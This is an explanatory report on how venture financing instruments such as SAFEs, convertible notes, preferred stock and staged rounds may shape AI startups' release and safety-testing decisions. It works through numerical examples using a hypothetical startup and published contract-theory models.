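# Venture financing and risky release decisions at AI startups

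## How AI startups are financed and what a release decision involves

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares, or for a promise of shares later. Most of these investments return little, and investors depend on the few companies that grow enormously. Venture investors and large technology companies funded the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of AI models. A company that builds such a model must decide when to release it, how much to test it first, and whether to publish its weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a copy.

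Financial interests can conflict with caution. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after pressure from investors and employees. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, interpret the episode as a sign of tension between the company's mission and its for-profit arm. A narrower suspicion is that the contract terms on which investors fund AI startups reward riskier releases.

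### From a first cheque to a sale

Kestrel, an imaginary startup, has two founders, a prototype language model and no revenue. Nobody can say what it is worth, so its first investor pays $1 million through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), which entitles the investor to shares when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. The startup investor Y Combinator introduced the SAFE in 2013. Carta's *In the pre-seed market, valuation caps on new SAFEs keep getting bigger* (2026), which draws on the share records Carta keeps for startups, reports that SAFEs made up 93% of the earliest ("pre-seed") rounds by the second quarter of 2026. An older instrument, the convertible note, serves the same purpose but is a loan, whereas a SAFE is not debt and never falls due. Staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), describe the convertible note as debt that typically turns into preferred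 stock at the next funding round.

Usually the only number to negotiate is the valuation cap, the highest company valuation at which the SAFE converts into shares. Kestrel's cap is $10 million, so the $1 million buys at least 10% of the company, measured just before the next round's money arrives. The investor gets 10% even if that round values Kestrel far above the cap, and more if it values Kestrel below the cap. Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide* also explains what happens if there is no next round. If another company buys Kestrel first, the investor gets the larger of the original $1 million and what the shares would have fetched. If Kestrel shuts down, the investor is owed the $1 million, but creditors are paid first.

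A year later, a venture fund leads Kestrel's Series A, its first round of preferred stock. The fund invests $10 million at a valuation of $40 million before the investment, so the post-money valuation is $50 million. The fund now holds 20%, the SAFE investor 8%, and the founders and staff 72%. There are 10 million shares, at $5 each. A real round would also set aside shares for future employees.

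Preferred stock carries rights that the founders' common stock lacks. The National Venture Capital Association's model *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020) sets out the options. A liquidation preference entitles an investor to a set sum from a sale of the company before common shareholders receive anything. Holders of non-participating preferred stock can either take that sum or convert to common stock and take a share of the whole. Holders of participating preferred stock get the set sum and then a share of what remains, sometimes up to a limit. Y Combinator's *Series A Term Sheet Template* lists participation among "dirty" terms, and it has become rare. Of the 162 financings counted in Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026), 98.1% used non-participating stock, and 97.5% set the preference at exactly the amount invested. These deals come from one law firm's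 clients, not the whole market, but a theory that depends on participating stock applies to few current American deals.

The fund also gets a seat on Kestrel's board and can veto a sale of the company, heavy borrowing, and new shares that rank equal to or above its own. Launching a product is not on NVCA's list of actions that need the preferred shareholders' consent. An investor who wants a say in a launch would work mainly through the board, which, according to Fan and Nguyen, hires and fires senior managers, approves budgets and guides strategy.

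Kestrel raises $50 million in its Series B at a valuation of $200 million before the investment, or $20 a share. That is four times its valuation at the end of the Series A, $50 million, and a good step-up even in this market. The median step-up in the first half of 2026 was 2.2 times for AI companies and 1.6 times for others, according to the PitchBook-NVCA *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly survey.

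Newspapers would now call Kestrel a $250 million company, which is the $20 price multiplied by all 12.5 million shares. This calculation values a founder's common share, which has no preference, as highly as a new preferred share. Headline figures for the largest rounds can mislead further. According to PitchBook-NVCA, the headline valuation usually reflects the highest price in the round, which not every investor pays, and $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round in 2026 came from earlier commitments.

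Kestrel has raised $61 million in three rounds, each of which investors could have declined. This arrangement, called staged financing, lets investors stop funding a company and means founders must have something to show before the cash runs out. That deadline can tempt founders to make short-term results look better in order to secure the next round, a practice known as window dressing.

Suppose the results had disappointed, and Kestrel had raised only $5 million in its second preferred round, selling 2 million shares at $2.50. That is a down round. The NVCA model protects the Series A fund by lowering the price at which its preferred shares convert into common stock:

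new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) / (A + C)

Here A is the number of shares before the round (10 million), B is the number that the new money would have bought at the old conversion price (1 million), and C is the number the company actually issued (2 million). The conversion price falls from $5 to about $4.58, so the fund's 2 million preferred shares now convert into about 2.18 million common ones. The founders have no such protection. Existing investors can also lose their preferred rights if their contract has a pay-to-play clause and they do not join a later round. Cooley found such a clause in 11.1% of deals, the highest share since its reports began in 2014. Down rounds made up only 7.7% of the same deals, but this count covers only completed financings and so excludes companies that could not raise money at all.

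If Kestrel does well, it either lists on a stock exchange or finds a buyer. A large enough listing automatically converts all preferred stock into common stock and ends the preferences, while a sale leaves them in force. If each investor's preference equals the amount they invested, the founders and staff get nothing from a sale at $61 million or less. In a sale at $1 billion, every investor converts to common stock, and the founders and staff receive $576 million for their 57.6% stake.

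### Whose money it is

The Series A fund was investing other people's money. SEC's *Private Funds* explains that a venture fund pools contributions from limited partners, and an adviser invests the pool for them. Limited partners are largely pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions, and they ultimately want cash. They have waited a long time for it. NVCA (2026) counted 18 companies going public in the third quarter of 2026, while 992 companies valued at $1 billion or more were still private.

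Unlike the limited partners, the fund's managers earn carried interest, a share of the fund's profits (typically 20%) that comes with no matching share of its losses. Because a few successes have to cover the losses on all the failures, managers also use a return target, the multiple of its money that the fund wants an investment to be capable of returning. A startup that will probably double in value and then stop growing may therefore suit its founders very well but have little appeal to the fund.

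Cloud-computing companies that invest in AI developers earn money whenever people use the models, even if their shares never rise in value. By January 2025 Microsoft had publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US competition regulator, found that such deals gave the cloud companies equity, shares of revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. When the FTC opened the inquiry in 2024, it asked the companies about "decisions around new product releases", but the staff's published summary of findings does not mention launch dates or testing.

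Investors have conflicting interests in open-weight models. High-quality free models threaten the market position of OpenAI and Anthropic, and therefore the funds that hold their shares, but they also create demand for chips and computing. According to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz signed a public letter in support of open-weight models. Microsoft also has a large stake in OpenAI, so it has reasons both to support and to oppose them.

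US venture investment came to $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and 86% of it went to AI companies, by PitchBook-NVCA's count. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $30 billion in the first quarter. With the $65 billion Anthropic raised in the second, the two companies took about 53% of all US venture investment in that half. Axios, citing PitchBook, put their share at over 60%, but that looks too high, because PitchBook-NVCA give 57.1% as the share of all companies with at least one female founder, a group that includes both. OpenAI and Anthropic raised their money in a handful of deals, while AI startups as a whole closed 3,258. Kestrel resembles the typical startup, but most of the money went to companies quite unlike it.

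### What a release decision involves

Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, drew up a scale of six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), based on systems released between 2018 and 2022.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read an announcement, if there is one | DeepMind's Gopher |
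| Gradual or staged | Use versions that the developer releases over a period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Send requests through the developer's own app or site | Midjourney |
| Cloud or programming interface | Build software on the model, sometimes adjust it | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter a copy, without every component, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The same, with data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

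Hosted access and access through a programming interface are both forms of hosted release, in which the model stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, limit use or cut a customer off. Downloadable and fully open models have open weights, so their users can remove safeguards such as content filters, and the developer has little way of knowing who has done so. Solaiman sees benefits as well as risks in openness, because outsiders can audit and study open models, and open release keeps control of the technology from being concentrated in a few rich companies.

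Staged release differs from the other levels in the table because it describes *when* outsiders get a model, while the others describe *how much* they get. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms, and the model ended up downloadable. People often treat timing and access as one choice, but a company can decide them separately. If Kestrel opened a chat service to the public after a weekend of testing, that could well be more dangerous than publishing its weights after a year of careful testing, even though the chat service is less open.

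The choices also differ in how easily Kestrel can reverse them. If a hosted model is faulty, Kestrel can repair it or shut it off the same day and run the tests it skipped, although this does nothing for people already harmed. It can also publish the model's weights later, but it cannot undo that because other people will have copies. Delay is the easiest choice to reverse, since Kestrel can launch at any time, but it cannot get back customers who signed with a rival in the meantime. Investors and founders bear that loss, while the harm from an early launch may fall on other people.

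### The claim as a chain

The suspicion that financing terms lead AI startups to make risky releases depends on three claims. The first is that the terms change what founders or investors gain from each possible outcome. The second is that this change leads the company to a different release decision. The third is that the decision increases external harm, meaning damage to people who are neither investors in the company nor its staff. A risky release is a launch or publication that raises the chance of such harm through less testing, weaker safeguards or wider access. All three claims have to be true, and each needs its own evidence.

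A startup's financial risk is easily confused with the risk it poses to the public. If Kestrel spends its last $20 million on an unproven training method, its investors may lose everything without anyone else being harmed. If a large customer instead offers a guaranteed contract on condition that Kestrel delivers next month, and Kestrel drops its safety tests to meet the date, its finances become safer but the public carries more risk. A contract that makes founders bolder with investors' money may therefore not affect the public, while one that makes them more cautious with money may cause harm.

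Nobody appears to have directly measured how financing terms affect AI releases, so the evidence is indirect. Contract theory can show whether a given contract makes a gamble financially worthwhile for a founder who cares about money, but "risk" in those models nearly always means the spread of financial returns. Statistical studies of venture-backed companies can test whether real firms behave as the models predict, but they mostly concern other industries, and investors may choose companies that were already inclined to take risks. The AI companies' own financing terms show what is rewarded, but not whether anyone acted on those incentives. Records of particular releases can show what a company knew and what pressure it was under, though a company has little reason to write down that it cut testing short for the sake of a funding round. Companies that altered the usual terms, by capping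 investors' returns or giving control to trustees, come closest to providing a comparison, but there are few of them and they differ from their rivals in many other ways.

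## Models of how convertible instruments change a founder's choice of risk

Founders hold common stock and venture investors usually hold preferred stock, so they can receive very different payouts from the same sale of a company. Scholars disagree about how that difference affects a founder's willingness to take risks, partly because they disagree about which side would otherwise take too much risk.

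Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, call the older answer the "monitor model". William Sahlman set it out in 1990, and Ronald Gilson brought it to a legal audience in 2003. In this model, founders know more about the business than their investors and may waste money or effort. Investors therefore pay founders mostly in shares, supply money in stages, take preferred stock and sit on the board. Sahlman and Gilson both saw that founders might then gamble, because common stock that pays nothing until investors recover their money resembles a stock option, and options gain value as outcomes become more spread out. Both expected investors' oversight to prevent this.

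The law professors Broughman and Wansley think this "gets risk backward". A founder usually has their career and most of their wealth tied to one company, while a venture fund has stakes in many, and the pension funds that invest in it hold many other assets. So they see the founder as the cautious party, whom investors have to persuade to take risks. Broughman and Wansley also doubt that investors still do much monitoring. Investors controlled 37.3% of startup boards after the Series A round in 2002, but only 10.1% in 2017.

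### How preferred stock can reverse a founder's choice

In Broughman and Wansley's worked example, a startup needs $20 million and raises it in two rounds of $10 million. After the first round, the founder chooses a cautious or a risky business strategy, a choice too complicated to write into a contract beforehand. The company then has good or bad luck, with even odds, and investors put in the second $10 million at a price that reflects that luck. After that, the company has good or bad luck again, with even odds, and is sold.

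Each strategy has four equally likely outcomes. The cautious strategy leads to a sale at $12 million or $25 million after a bad start and at $20 million or $75 million after a good start, for an average of $33 million. The risky strategy yields nothing or $50 million after a bad start and nothing or $150 million after a good start, for an average of $50 million.

Investors care only about the average payoff, because they can spread their risk. The founder values money by its square root, a common way for economists to represent a dislike of risk. To the founder, $16 million is therefore worth only twice as much as $4 million, and an even chance of $16 million or nothing is worth the same as a guaranteed $4 million.

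Suppose first that investors buy common stock. They compete to fund the startup, so they accept a stake on which they just break even on average. The second-round investors need 54% of a cautious company after a bad start and 21% after a good one; for a risky company they need 40% and 13%. The founder and the first-round investors divide the rest, which is worth $23 million on average under caution and $40 million under risk. The founder's fraction of that remainder is the same under both strategies, so it does not affect the ranking. The average square root of the remainder is 4.35 under caution and about 4.2 under risk, so the founder narrowly prefers caution.

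Suppose the investors instead hold participating preferred stock, with a preference equal to their $20 million investment. The founder then gets nothing from a sale at $12 million or $20 million, and a sale at $25 million leaves only $5 million after the preference is paid. The average square root is now about 2.4 for caution and 3.9 for risk, so the founder chooses risk.

A founder has reason to accept preferred stock because investors pay more for it. They expect the founder to choose the risky strategy, so they will pay $700,000 for each 1% of the company in preferred stock, against $230,000 in common stock. The founder's expected payout is $30 million with preferred stock and $13 million with common stock. Broughman and Wansley then subtract what the founder would pay to avoid the uncertainty, which removes most of the gain. Including the $2 million they allow for the pleasure of running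 one's own company, the founder's total is $14.74 million with preferred stock and $12.71 million with common stock.

Investors can also reward risk-taking outside the contract. If the company starts well, they might buy $2 million of the founder's shares during the second round, which would raise the founder's total to $17.20 million. By then they have seen which strategy the founder chose, so they can make the offer only to founders who took the risk. Broughman and Wansley also compare investors who have a reputation for leaving founders alone with investors who can replace them. The founder in their model slightly prefers to be left alone, even though replacement would make the company 10% more valuable after a bad start. If real founders choose investors in the same way, their investors, who are best placed to question a hasty launch, may have promised not to interfere.

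The example shows that preferred stock can reverse a founder's choice, but not how often it does. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge that other figures might give different results.

### Convertible preferred stock bends the payoff twice

Participating stock is rare in current American deals, as Cooley's figures showed. Broughman and Wansley think convertible preferred stock usually has similar effects, because it also leaves founders with nothing until investors can recover their money. They concede that convertible preferred stock could sometimes discourage risk.

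The example below uses their sale prices but simplifies the rest. The founder holds 60% of the company, the investors hold 40%, and the preference is $20 million. Investors convert to common stock if the company sells for more than $50 million, because their 40% is then worth more than the $20 million preference. Each row has a one-in-four chance under its strategy, except the risky strategy's failure, which has a one-in-two chance.

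| Strategy and sale price | Founder, if investors hold common stock | Founder, if investors hold convertible preferred | Investors, with convertible preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, $12 million | $7.2 million | $0 | $12 million |
| Cautious, $20 million | $12 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Cautious, $25 million | $15 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Cautious, $75 million | $45 million | $45 million | $30 million |
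| Risky, $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Risky, $50 million | $30 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Risky, $150 million | $90 million | $90 million | $60 million |

With common stock, the founder's average utility (the average square root of the payoff in millions) is 4.18 for caution and 3.74 for risk. With convertible preferred stock, it is 2.24 for caution and still 3.74 for risk. The founder now prefers risk because the contract takes away most of what the founder would have earned by being careful.

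Investors collect $20.5 million on average from the cautious strategy and $20 million from the risky one, so they have almost no reason to prefer either. If they held common stock, they would collect $13.2 million from the cautious strategy and $20 million from the risky one, and would prefer the risky one. In this illustration, the liquidation preference makes the investors less inclined to take risks and the founder more inclined. Investors who still press for risk must have some other motive, such as the fund managers' carried interest or the fund's dependence on a few very large successes.

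The founder gets nothing from a sale at or below $20 million, every extra dollar between $20 million and $50 million, and 60 cents of each extra dollar above $50 million. This gives the founder a reason to gamble when the company could sell for $20 million. A certain sale at that price would pay the founder nothing, while an even chance of selling for $0 or $40 million would pay $10 million on average. The investors would prefer the certain sale, because it would pay them $20 million and the gamble would pay them only $10 million on average.

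At $50 million the interests are reversed. A guaranteed sale at that price pays the founder $30 million. An even chance of a $20 million or $80 million sale pays the founder either nothing or $48 million, an average of $24 million. Even a risk-neutral founder would refuse that gamble, but would be indifferent to it if everyone held common stock. The gamble raises the investors' average payout by the $6 million the founder loses, from $20 million to $26 million.

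Sanga and Talley (2024), in *Don't Go Chasing Waterfalls*, find the same pattern in a more general model. Preferred stockholders are too eager to shut down low-value companies and to continue high-value ones, while common shareholders err in the opposite direction. The conflict is worst when a company's value is near its liquidation preference or the conversion point. Fried and Ganor (2006) had already warned that preferred stockholders who control the board may distort a company's strategy and favor an early exit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors always push for more risk.

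The effect of preferences on founders' choice of risk therefore depends on the company's likely sale price. Kestrel raised $61 million, and all its investors convert to common stock if it sells for more than $250 million. If every strategy its founders are considering would lead to a sale at $500 million or more, the preferences don't affect their choice. If Kestrel is struggling and would probably sell for about $60 million, a cautious sale pays the founders almost nothing, so they have a strong incentive to take more risk.

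### From a financial gamble to a risky release

Neither the founder nor the investors pay for external harm in these examples. Suppose the risky strategy also creates a 1-in-100 chance of an accident that costs outsiders $1.8 billion, while the cautious strategy creates none. The expected harm is $18 million, but the risky strategy is worth only $17 million more than the cautious one on average ($50 million less $33 million), so society would be better off with caution. The founder with convertible preferred investors still chooses the risky strategy, because it gives the founder 3.74 and caution gives 2.24. More generally, the risky strategy is worse for society when its expected external harm exceeds that of the cautious strategy by more than $17 million.

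That threshold weighs every dollar equally, whoever receives it. The threshold is far lower if the founder's dislike of uncertainty counts as a real loss. In Broughman and Wansley's figures, investors break even under either contract, so the founder's gain of about $2 million from switching to participating preferred stock and the risky strategy is the two sides' entire joint gain. Extra expected harm above that amount would outweigh it.

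Courts could make the founder take the harm into account by making the company pay for it, but a company worth $150 million cannot pay $1.8 billion. Broughman and Wansley warn that outsiders will bear some losses because the companies responsible cannot pay, and that other harms will emerge only after the investors have sold.

Calling a risky release the financially risky strategy requires a further argument. Broughman and Wansley call a strategy high-risk if it makes returns more volatile than the alternatives would. Since they cannot observe the alternatives a real company had, they look for signs such as larger short-term losses, departures from good management practice or a greater likelihood of legal penalties. One of their cases comes close to a release decision. Reid Hoffman, a cofounder of LinkedIn and a venture investor, tells startups in a hurry that they should launch products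 that embarrass them, spend less on security and leave less urgent problems unsolved. But Broughman and Wansley also point out that the management theorists who first recommended launching a bare-bones product wanted to reduce risk, because a company that hears from customers early is less likely to spend its money on something nobody wants.

Suppose Kestrel has six months of cash left. It could launch a half-tested model now, which would bring in steady revenue and probably lead to a modest sale. Or it could spend four months on tests, after which it might win hospitals and banks as customers or find that a rival had taken the market. Launching early is then the safer choice financially, and delaying is the riskier one. If the early launch has the sale prices of the cautious strategy and delay has those of the risky one, the convertible preferred stock in the table leads the founder to wait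 and test, while common stock leads the founder to launch. The same contract therefore has the opposite effect on the public from before. Whether launching early or delaying is the bigger financial risk for a particular AI startup depends on its market, cash and rivals, and cannot be determined from contract theory.

The assumption that the gamble is worth more on average also matters, though mainly for the investors. If the risky sale prices in the table are 40% lower, at $30 million and $90 million, the average falls to $30 million, below the $33 million from the cautious choice. A founder whose investors hold convertible preferred stock still gambles, because the founder's average utility is 2.63 from gambling and 2.24 from caution. The investors' average falls to $14 million, compared with $20.5 million under caution, so they have good reason to stop the founder. Sahlman and Gilson worried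 about this conflict. Even investors who care nothing for the public should worry about a skipped safety test that is likely to destroy the company's value, but they have no such reason to object when the harm falls on other people and the company still makes money.

### When conversion discourages window dressing

Staged financing gives founders a reason to window-dress their early results, because good results make the investor less likely to stop funding the company. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) shows how a convertible can remove this incentive. If the investor holds one, good results also make the investor more likely to convert and take a substantial fraction of the equity, so window dressing can leave the founder with a smaller share of the company.

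As a hypothetical example, suppose window dressing raises the founder's chance of getting the next round from 60% to 80%, and the round is worth $5 million to the founder. The expected gain is 20% of $5 million, or $1 million. Suppose it also raises the chance that the investor converts from 20% to 50%, and conversion costs the founder $4 million. The expected loss is 30% of $4 million, or $1.2 million, so the founder is better off reporting honestly. If the convertible were designed so that conversion cost the founder only $3 million, the expected loss would be $900,000 and the founder would cheat.

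*Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997) compares convertible debt with a plain mixture of debt and equity, and argues that the founder always manipulates the results under the mixture. The summary of another version, *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Debt*, makes the weaker claim that convertible debt leads to less manipulation.

This result and Broughman and Wansley's concern different behavior. Here a convertible discourages the founder from inflating early results, whereas in their model it encourages the founder to take more risk. A founder could do either without the other, by reporting honestly on a very risky strategy or by inflating the user numbers of a safe business. The two results conflict directly only where the same act both increases risk and improves the early figures, as a premature launch might.

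Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, disputes the remedy. In this model investors use early results to decide whether to replace the founder, and the founder must also work hard for the company to succeed. A convertible deters cheating by shrinking the founder's stake after good results, but that also shrinks the reward for the work that produces good results. A payment to founders who lose their jobs works better, because it makes honesty about bad results less costly and leaves the reward for success alone. Laux derives the amount of manipulation as:

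m = (1 − a) × (B + Y<sub>l</sub> − Y<sub>r</sub>) / k

Here *m* is the chance that a weak founder's results will look good, and *a* is the chance that the founder turns out to be a capable manager. *B* is the personal value of staying in charge, Y<sub>l</sub> is the founder's pay for staying when the company does badly, Y<sub>r</sub> is the exit payment and *k* reflects how costly manipulation is. If *a* is one half, *B* is 2, Y<sub>l</sub> is zero and *k* is 2, then *m* is 50% without an exit payment. An exit payment of 1 lowers *m* to 25%, and a payment of 2 removes manipulation.

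Generous exit payments use up money that investors need to break even, so a founder with little wealth and a great need for capital may get funding only on terms that make some manipulation worthwhile. Laux expects this problem to be worse in sectors where outsiders struggle to judge performance, and gives artificial intelligence and biotechnology as examples. Laux also predicts less manipulation where startups need less capital, as internet companies did after cloud computing became available. By the same logic, there should be more manipulation at startups that must pay for large training runs. These predictions come from a model, and Laux does not test them on AI companies.

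Laux's examples of window dressing are steep discounts that bring sales forward, promotions that inflate user engagement, and flattering definitions of a metric. These mislead investors but do little harm to anyone else. Window dressing endangers the public when the quickest way to improve the figures is to release an unready product. If Kestrel needs a million users before its next round and opens its chat service before the safety tests are finished, the release is risky even though the user figures are genuine.

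### Ordinary notes and SAFEs work differently

The convertible in Cornelli and Yosha's theory takes more from the founder when results are good, whereas the notes that young startups usually sign do nearly the reverse. According to Ask the VC's *what are qualified conditions of debt conversion*, convertible debt normally converts automatically when the company completes a financing of a set size, or when the holder chooses. A strong early result may therefore trigger conversion, but the number of shares depends on the price in the new round. Taft's *The Case Against Conversion Discounts for Convertible Debt* (2023) explains that founders like to postpone setting a valuation because they hope a better product and more customers will justify a higher one later.

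For example, a $2 million note might have a 20% discount and a $10 million valuation cap. The holder converts at 80% of the price new investors pay, or at the price set by the cap if that is lower. Ignoring interest, the note converts as follows, where the pre-money valuation is the company's value before the new investment and existing shares are those outstanding before the note converts.

| Pre-money valuation in the new round | Valuation at which the note converts | New shares for the note holder, as a share of existing shares |
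|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $6.4 million (discount) | 31% |
| $12 million | $9.6 million (discount) | 21% |
| $20 million | $10 million (cap) | 20% |

If better-looking results raise the valuation from $8 million to $12 million, the note holder gets about a third fewer shares. Above $12.5 million the cap applies, and the holder's stake stays at 20% however high the valuation goes. Better-looking results never give the holder more shares. A founder who polishes the results is more likely to get the next round and also gives up less of the company to the note holder.

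The cap takes away part of the founder's reward for a higher valuation. At a valuation of $20 million, the holder gets 20% instead of the 12.5% they would get without the cap, and those shares are worth $4 million at the new round's price. But the founder still gains from a higher valuation, because the company can raise the new money by selling fewer shares.

SAFEs have much the same effect. Kestrel's SAFE has a cap and no discount, so a higher valuation in the next round never gives its holder a larger percentage. As the law firm Frost Brown Todd (2024) notes, a SAFE also ranks ahead of common stock, which creates a small version of the first bend in the founder's payoff. Kestrel's SAFE is for only $1 million, so it can hardly affect a choice between outcomes worth tens of millions.

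Convertible preferred stock is closer to the instrument in Cornelli and Yosha's model, because its holders can choose whether to take a fixed share of the company. But they normally choose when the company is sold, long after a founder might have dressed up early results. The theory gives little reason to expect American startups' standard instruments to discourage window dressing.

### A tax explanation for preferred stock

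All of these theories treat the financing contract as an answer to problems between founders and investors. In *Understanding Venture Capital Structure*, Gilson and Schizer (2003) argue that American tax law is an important reason for the popularity of convertible preferred stock. They cite a sample of 200 venture rounds, 94.5% of which used it.

If investors pay $100 a share for common stock and a new manager pays $1 for the same stock, the manager has received $99 a share in pay. On 1,100 shares, that is about $109,000 of income, taxed immediately at ordinary rates even though the manager probably cannot sell the shares. If the investors buy preferred stock instead, the company can argue that common stock is worth far less, because the preferred holders would take almost everything if the company closed the day after the round. The manager then owes little or no tax at first and pays the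 lower capital gains rate on a later sale. Practitioners told Gilson and Schizer that Silicon Valley companies once followed a "ten-to-one rule", which valued common stock at a tenth of the preferred price.

Gilson and Schizer call this valuation economically naive. A startup's common stock is valuable because the company might become enormous, and a valuation based on an imaginary closure leaves out that possibility. The tax authorities had nevertheless shown little interest in challenging the practice. Evidence from Canada, where the tax rules differ, gives the tax explanation some support. American venture investors were much less likely to use convertible preferred stock there, though Canadian startups presumably have the same problems of trust and incentives. A later article, *Examining the Tax Advantage of Founders' Stock* (2012), questions the tax advantage itself.

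Gilson and Schizer accompany their tax argument with a criticism of the incentive models. They doubt that a liquidation preference often changes payouts. A failed internet company may own only a customer list, some computers and perhaps a patent, and its creditors are paid first. If a company is very successful, its investors convert to common stock. The preference matters between these extremes, when a company that has roughly broken even is sold, and Gilson and Schizer suspect that such sales are too uncommon to explain the whole structure of convertible financing. Some economists had recommended convertibles as a restraint on gambling, since the right to convert gives investors part of any windfall. Gilson and Schizer reply that plain common stock would do that just as well.

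This objection challenges a central assumption in Broughman and Wansley's example. Their founder changes strategy because the liquidation preference takes all the proceeds of a sale at $12 million or $20 million and most of the proceeds at $25 million. If the cautious strategy could end only in failure or in a sale above the conversion point, convertible preferred stock would not change the founder's choice. Broughman and Wansley cite a finding that about three quarters of founders receive nothing when their company reaches its end. This finding does not answer the objection, because a founder whose company is worth nothing receives nothing under any contract.

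Even if companies issue preferred stock to save their managers tax, it can still affect founders' choice of risk by leaving them with little to gain from a modest sale. But the tax explanation makes the near-universal use of preferred stock poor evidence that investors chose it to encourage founders to take risks. Investors would have had reason to use it even if every founder was already willing to take as much risk as they wanted.

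## Models of staged rounds, valuation step-ups and fund return targets

A liquidation preference matters only at a sale, which may be years away. The next funding round usually comes sooner, and its price determines how much of the company the founders keep.

### What a higher price is worth

Suppose Kestrel, which investors last valued at $250 million, wants to raise another $100 million. At a pre-money valuation of $400 million it has to sell 20% of the company, and at $900 million only 10%. The founders and staff hold 57.6% before the round, so they keep 46.1% at the lower valuation and 51.8% at the higher one. If Kestrel later sells for $1 billion, they receive $57.6 million more with the higher valuation than with the lower one.

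Launching before raising money might bring Kestrel the higher price if the launch is popular, but it could also flop. Suppose the launch has a one-in-three chance of making Kestrel worth $1 billion, counting the new $100 million, and a two-in-three chance of leaving it worth $250 million. Investors who know these odds and invest before the launch will value the company at the weighted average, $500 million, and take 20% of it for their $100 million.

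| Order of events | Existing shareholders' stake after a success | After a flop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, then raise money | $900 million | $150 million | $400 million |
| Raise money, then launch | $800 million | $200 million | $400 million |

The order of launch and fundraising makes no difference on average. Founders who dislike uncertainty do better to raise the money first, so in this example the coming round is a reason to delay the launch. Launching first is better if the founders have private reasons to expect success, or if nobody will fund a product the public has not seen. It is also better if investors read too much into early figures, which gives founders an opportunity for the window dressing that Cornelli and Yosha analyzed.

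An AI founder interviewed for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recalled that investors in their previous startup wanted press coverage so that they could raise the next round at a higher valuation. But the founder also thought that startups have reason to put off earning revenue for as long as they can, because until then investors value them on their promise.

A flop would mean a down round. Kestrel would sell its new shares at $12, compared with $20 in the Series B, and the founders and staff would end up with 34.6% of the company instead of the 41.1% they would have kept at the old price. The anti-dilution formula in the NVCA's model terms would then lower the Series B investors' conversion price to $16.80, leaving the founders and staff with 33.8%. A harsher clause, the full ratchet, would lower the conversion price to $12 and leave the founders and staff with 32%.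 Under either clause, most of their dilution would come from the low price of the new shares.

The liquidation preferences, by then $161 million in all, would also start to matter again in a company worth only $250 million. Employees whose options were priced above the current share price would gain nothing by exercising them, and might leave.

A high valuation also raises the risk of a down round later. Once Kestrel has raised money at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, any lower valuation in the next round would make it a down round. If Kestrel had accepted $500 million instead, it could fall well short of expectations and still avoid one.

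### Running out of cash

Kestrel has $30 million in the bank and spends $5 million a month, so its cash will last six months. Safety tests would take four months and a funding round another three. If Kestrel tests, launches and then raises money, the money arrives a month after its cash runs out. It could cut the tests short, or it could finish them and raise money before the launch, at the $400 million valuation. If the founders are right that the launch will succeed, raising money before it costs them and their staff $57.6 million.

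An existing investor could solve the problem by lending $5 million through a convertible note with a 20% discount. The note would later convert into shares worth $6.25 million. The extra $1.25 million is a small price for keeping both the tests and the $900 million valuation. So the pressure to cut the tests depends more on whether the startup can get a loan than on the size of the step-up.

Investors may refuse to fund even a sound company. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) uses "financing risk" for the chance that later investors will not fund a company even though its prospects, if fully funded, have not worsened. In the paper's model, a startup needs the same sum every period, and in each period it may fail, find a buyer or need another round. Investors also see a signal of whether others will fund startups next period. A buyer pays less for a startup that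 cannot raise money elsewhere, so the expectation that funding will be scarce lowers the startup's value today, which can make it rational for every investor not to invest.

The figures behind their charts, read as millions of dollars, show how large the effect can be. The startup needs $100 million a period. It has a 20% chance of failing, a 50% chance of finding a buyer and a 30% chance of needing more money. A buyer pays $300 million when funding is plentiful and $100 million when it is scarce, and each of these market states has an 80% chance of lasting into the next period. With a 10% discount rate, the investment is worth about $23 million more than it costs when funding is plentiful and about $35 million less when it is scarce, according to their formula. If funding were always available, the investment would be worth $50 million more than it costs.

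Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's argument has a fairly direct implication for product launches, though they do not model them. If the market has a 20% chance of turning down each period, a company that must launch to raise money has reason to launch while investors are still funding companies. If it can already raise money, it should do so now and can then take its time testing.

Parry (2025), in *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, estimates that about 40% of American venture-backed startups first funded between 2005 and 2015 closed even though continuing would have been worth the cost, and that half of those would have gone public or been acquired with continued funding. These figures depend on Parry's model of how investors and startups find each other, because nobody can observe what a closed company would have become.

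### When patient money helps

In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, investors reduce financing risk only if they have committed in advance or can fund the startup for as long as it takes. An investor with enough money for just two periods would stop along with everyone else if the market had turned by the second, because investing more would lose money on average. For a startup that needs $5 million a period, funding it indefinitely at a 10% discount rate means setting aside $50 million.

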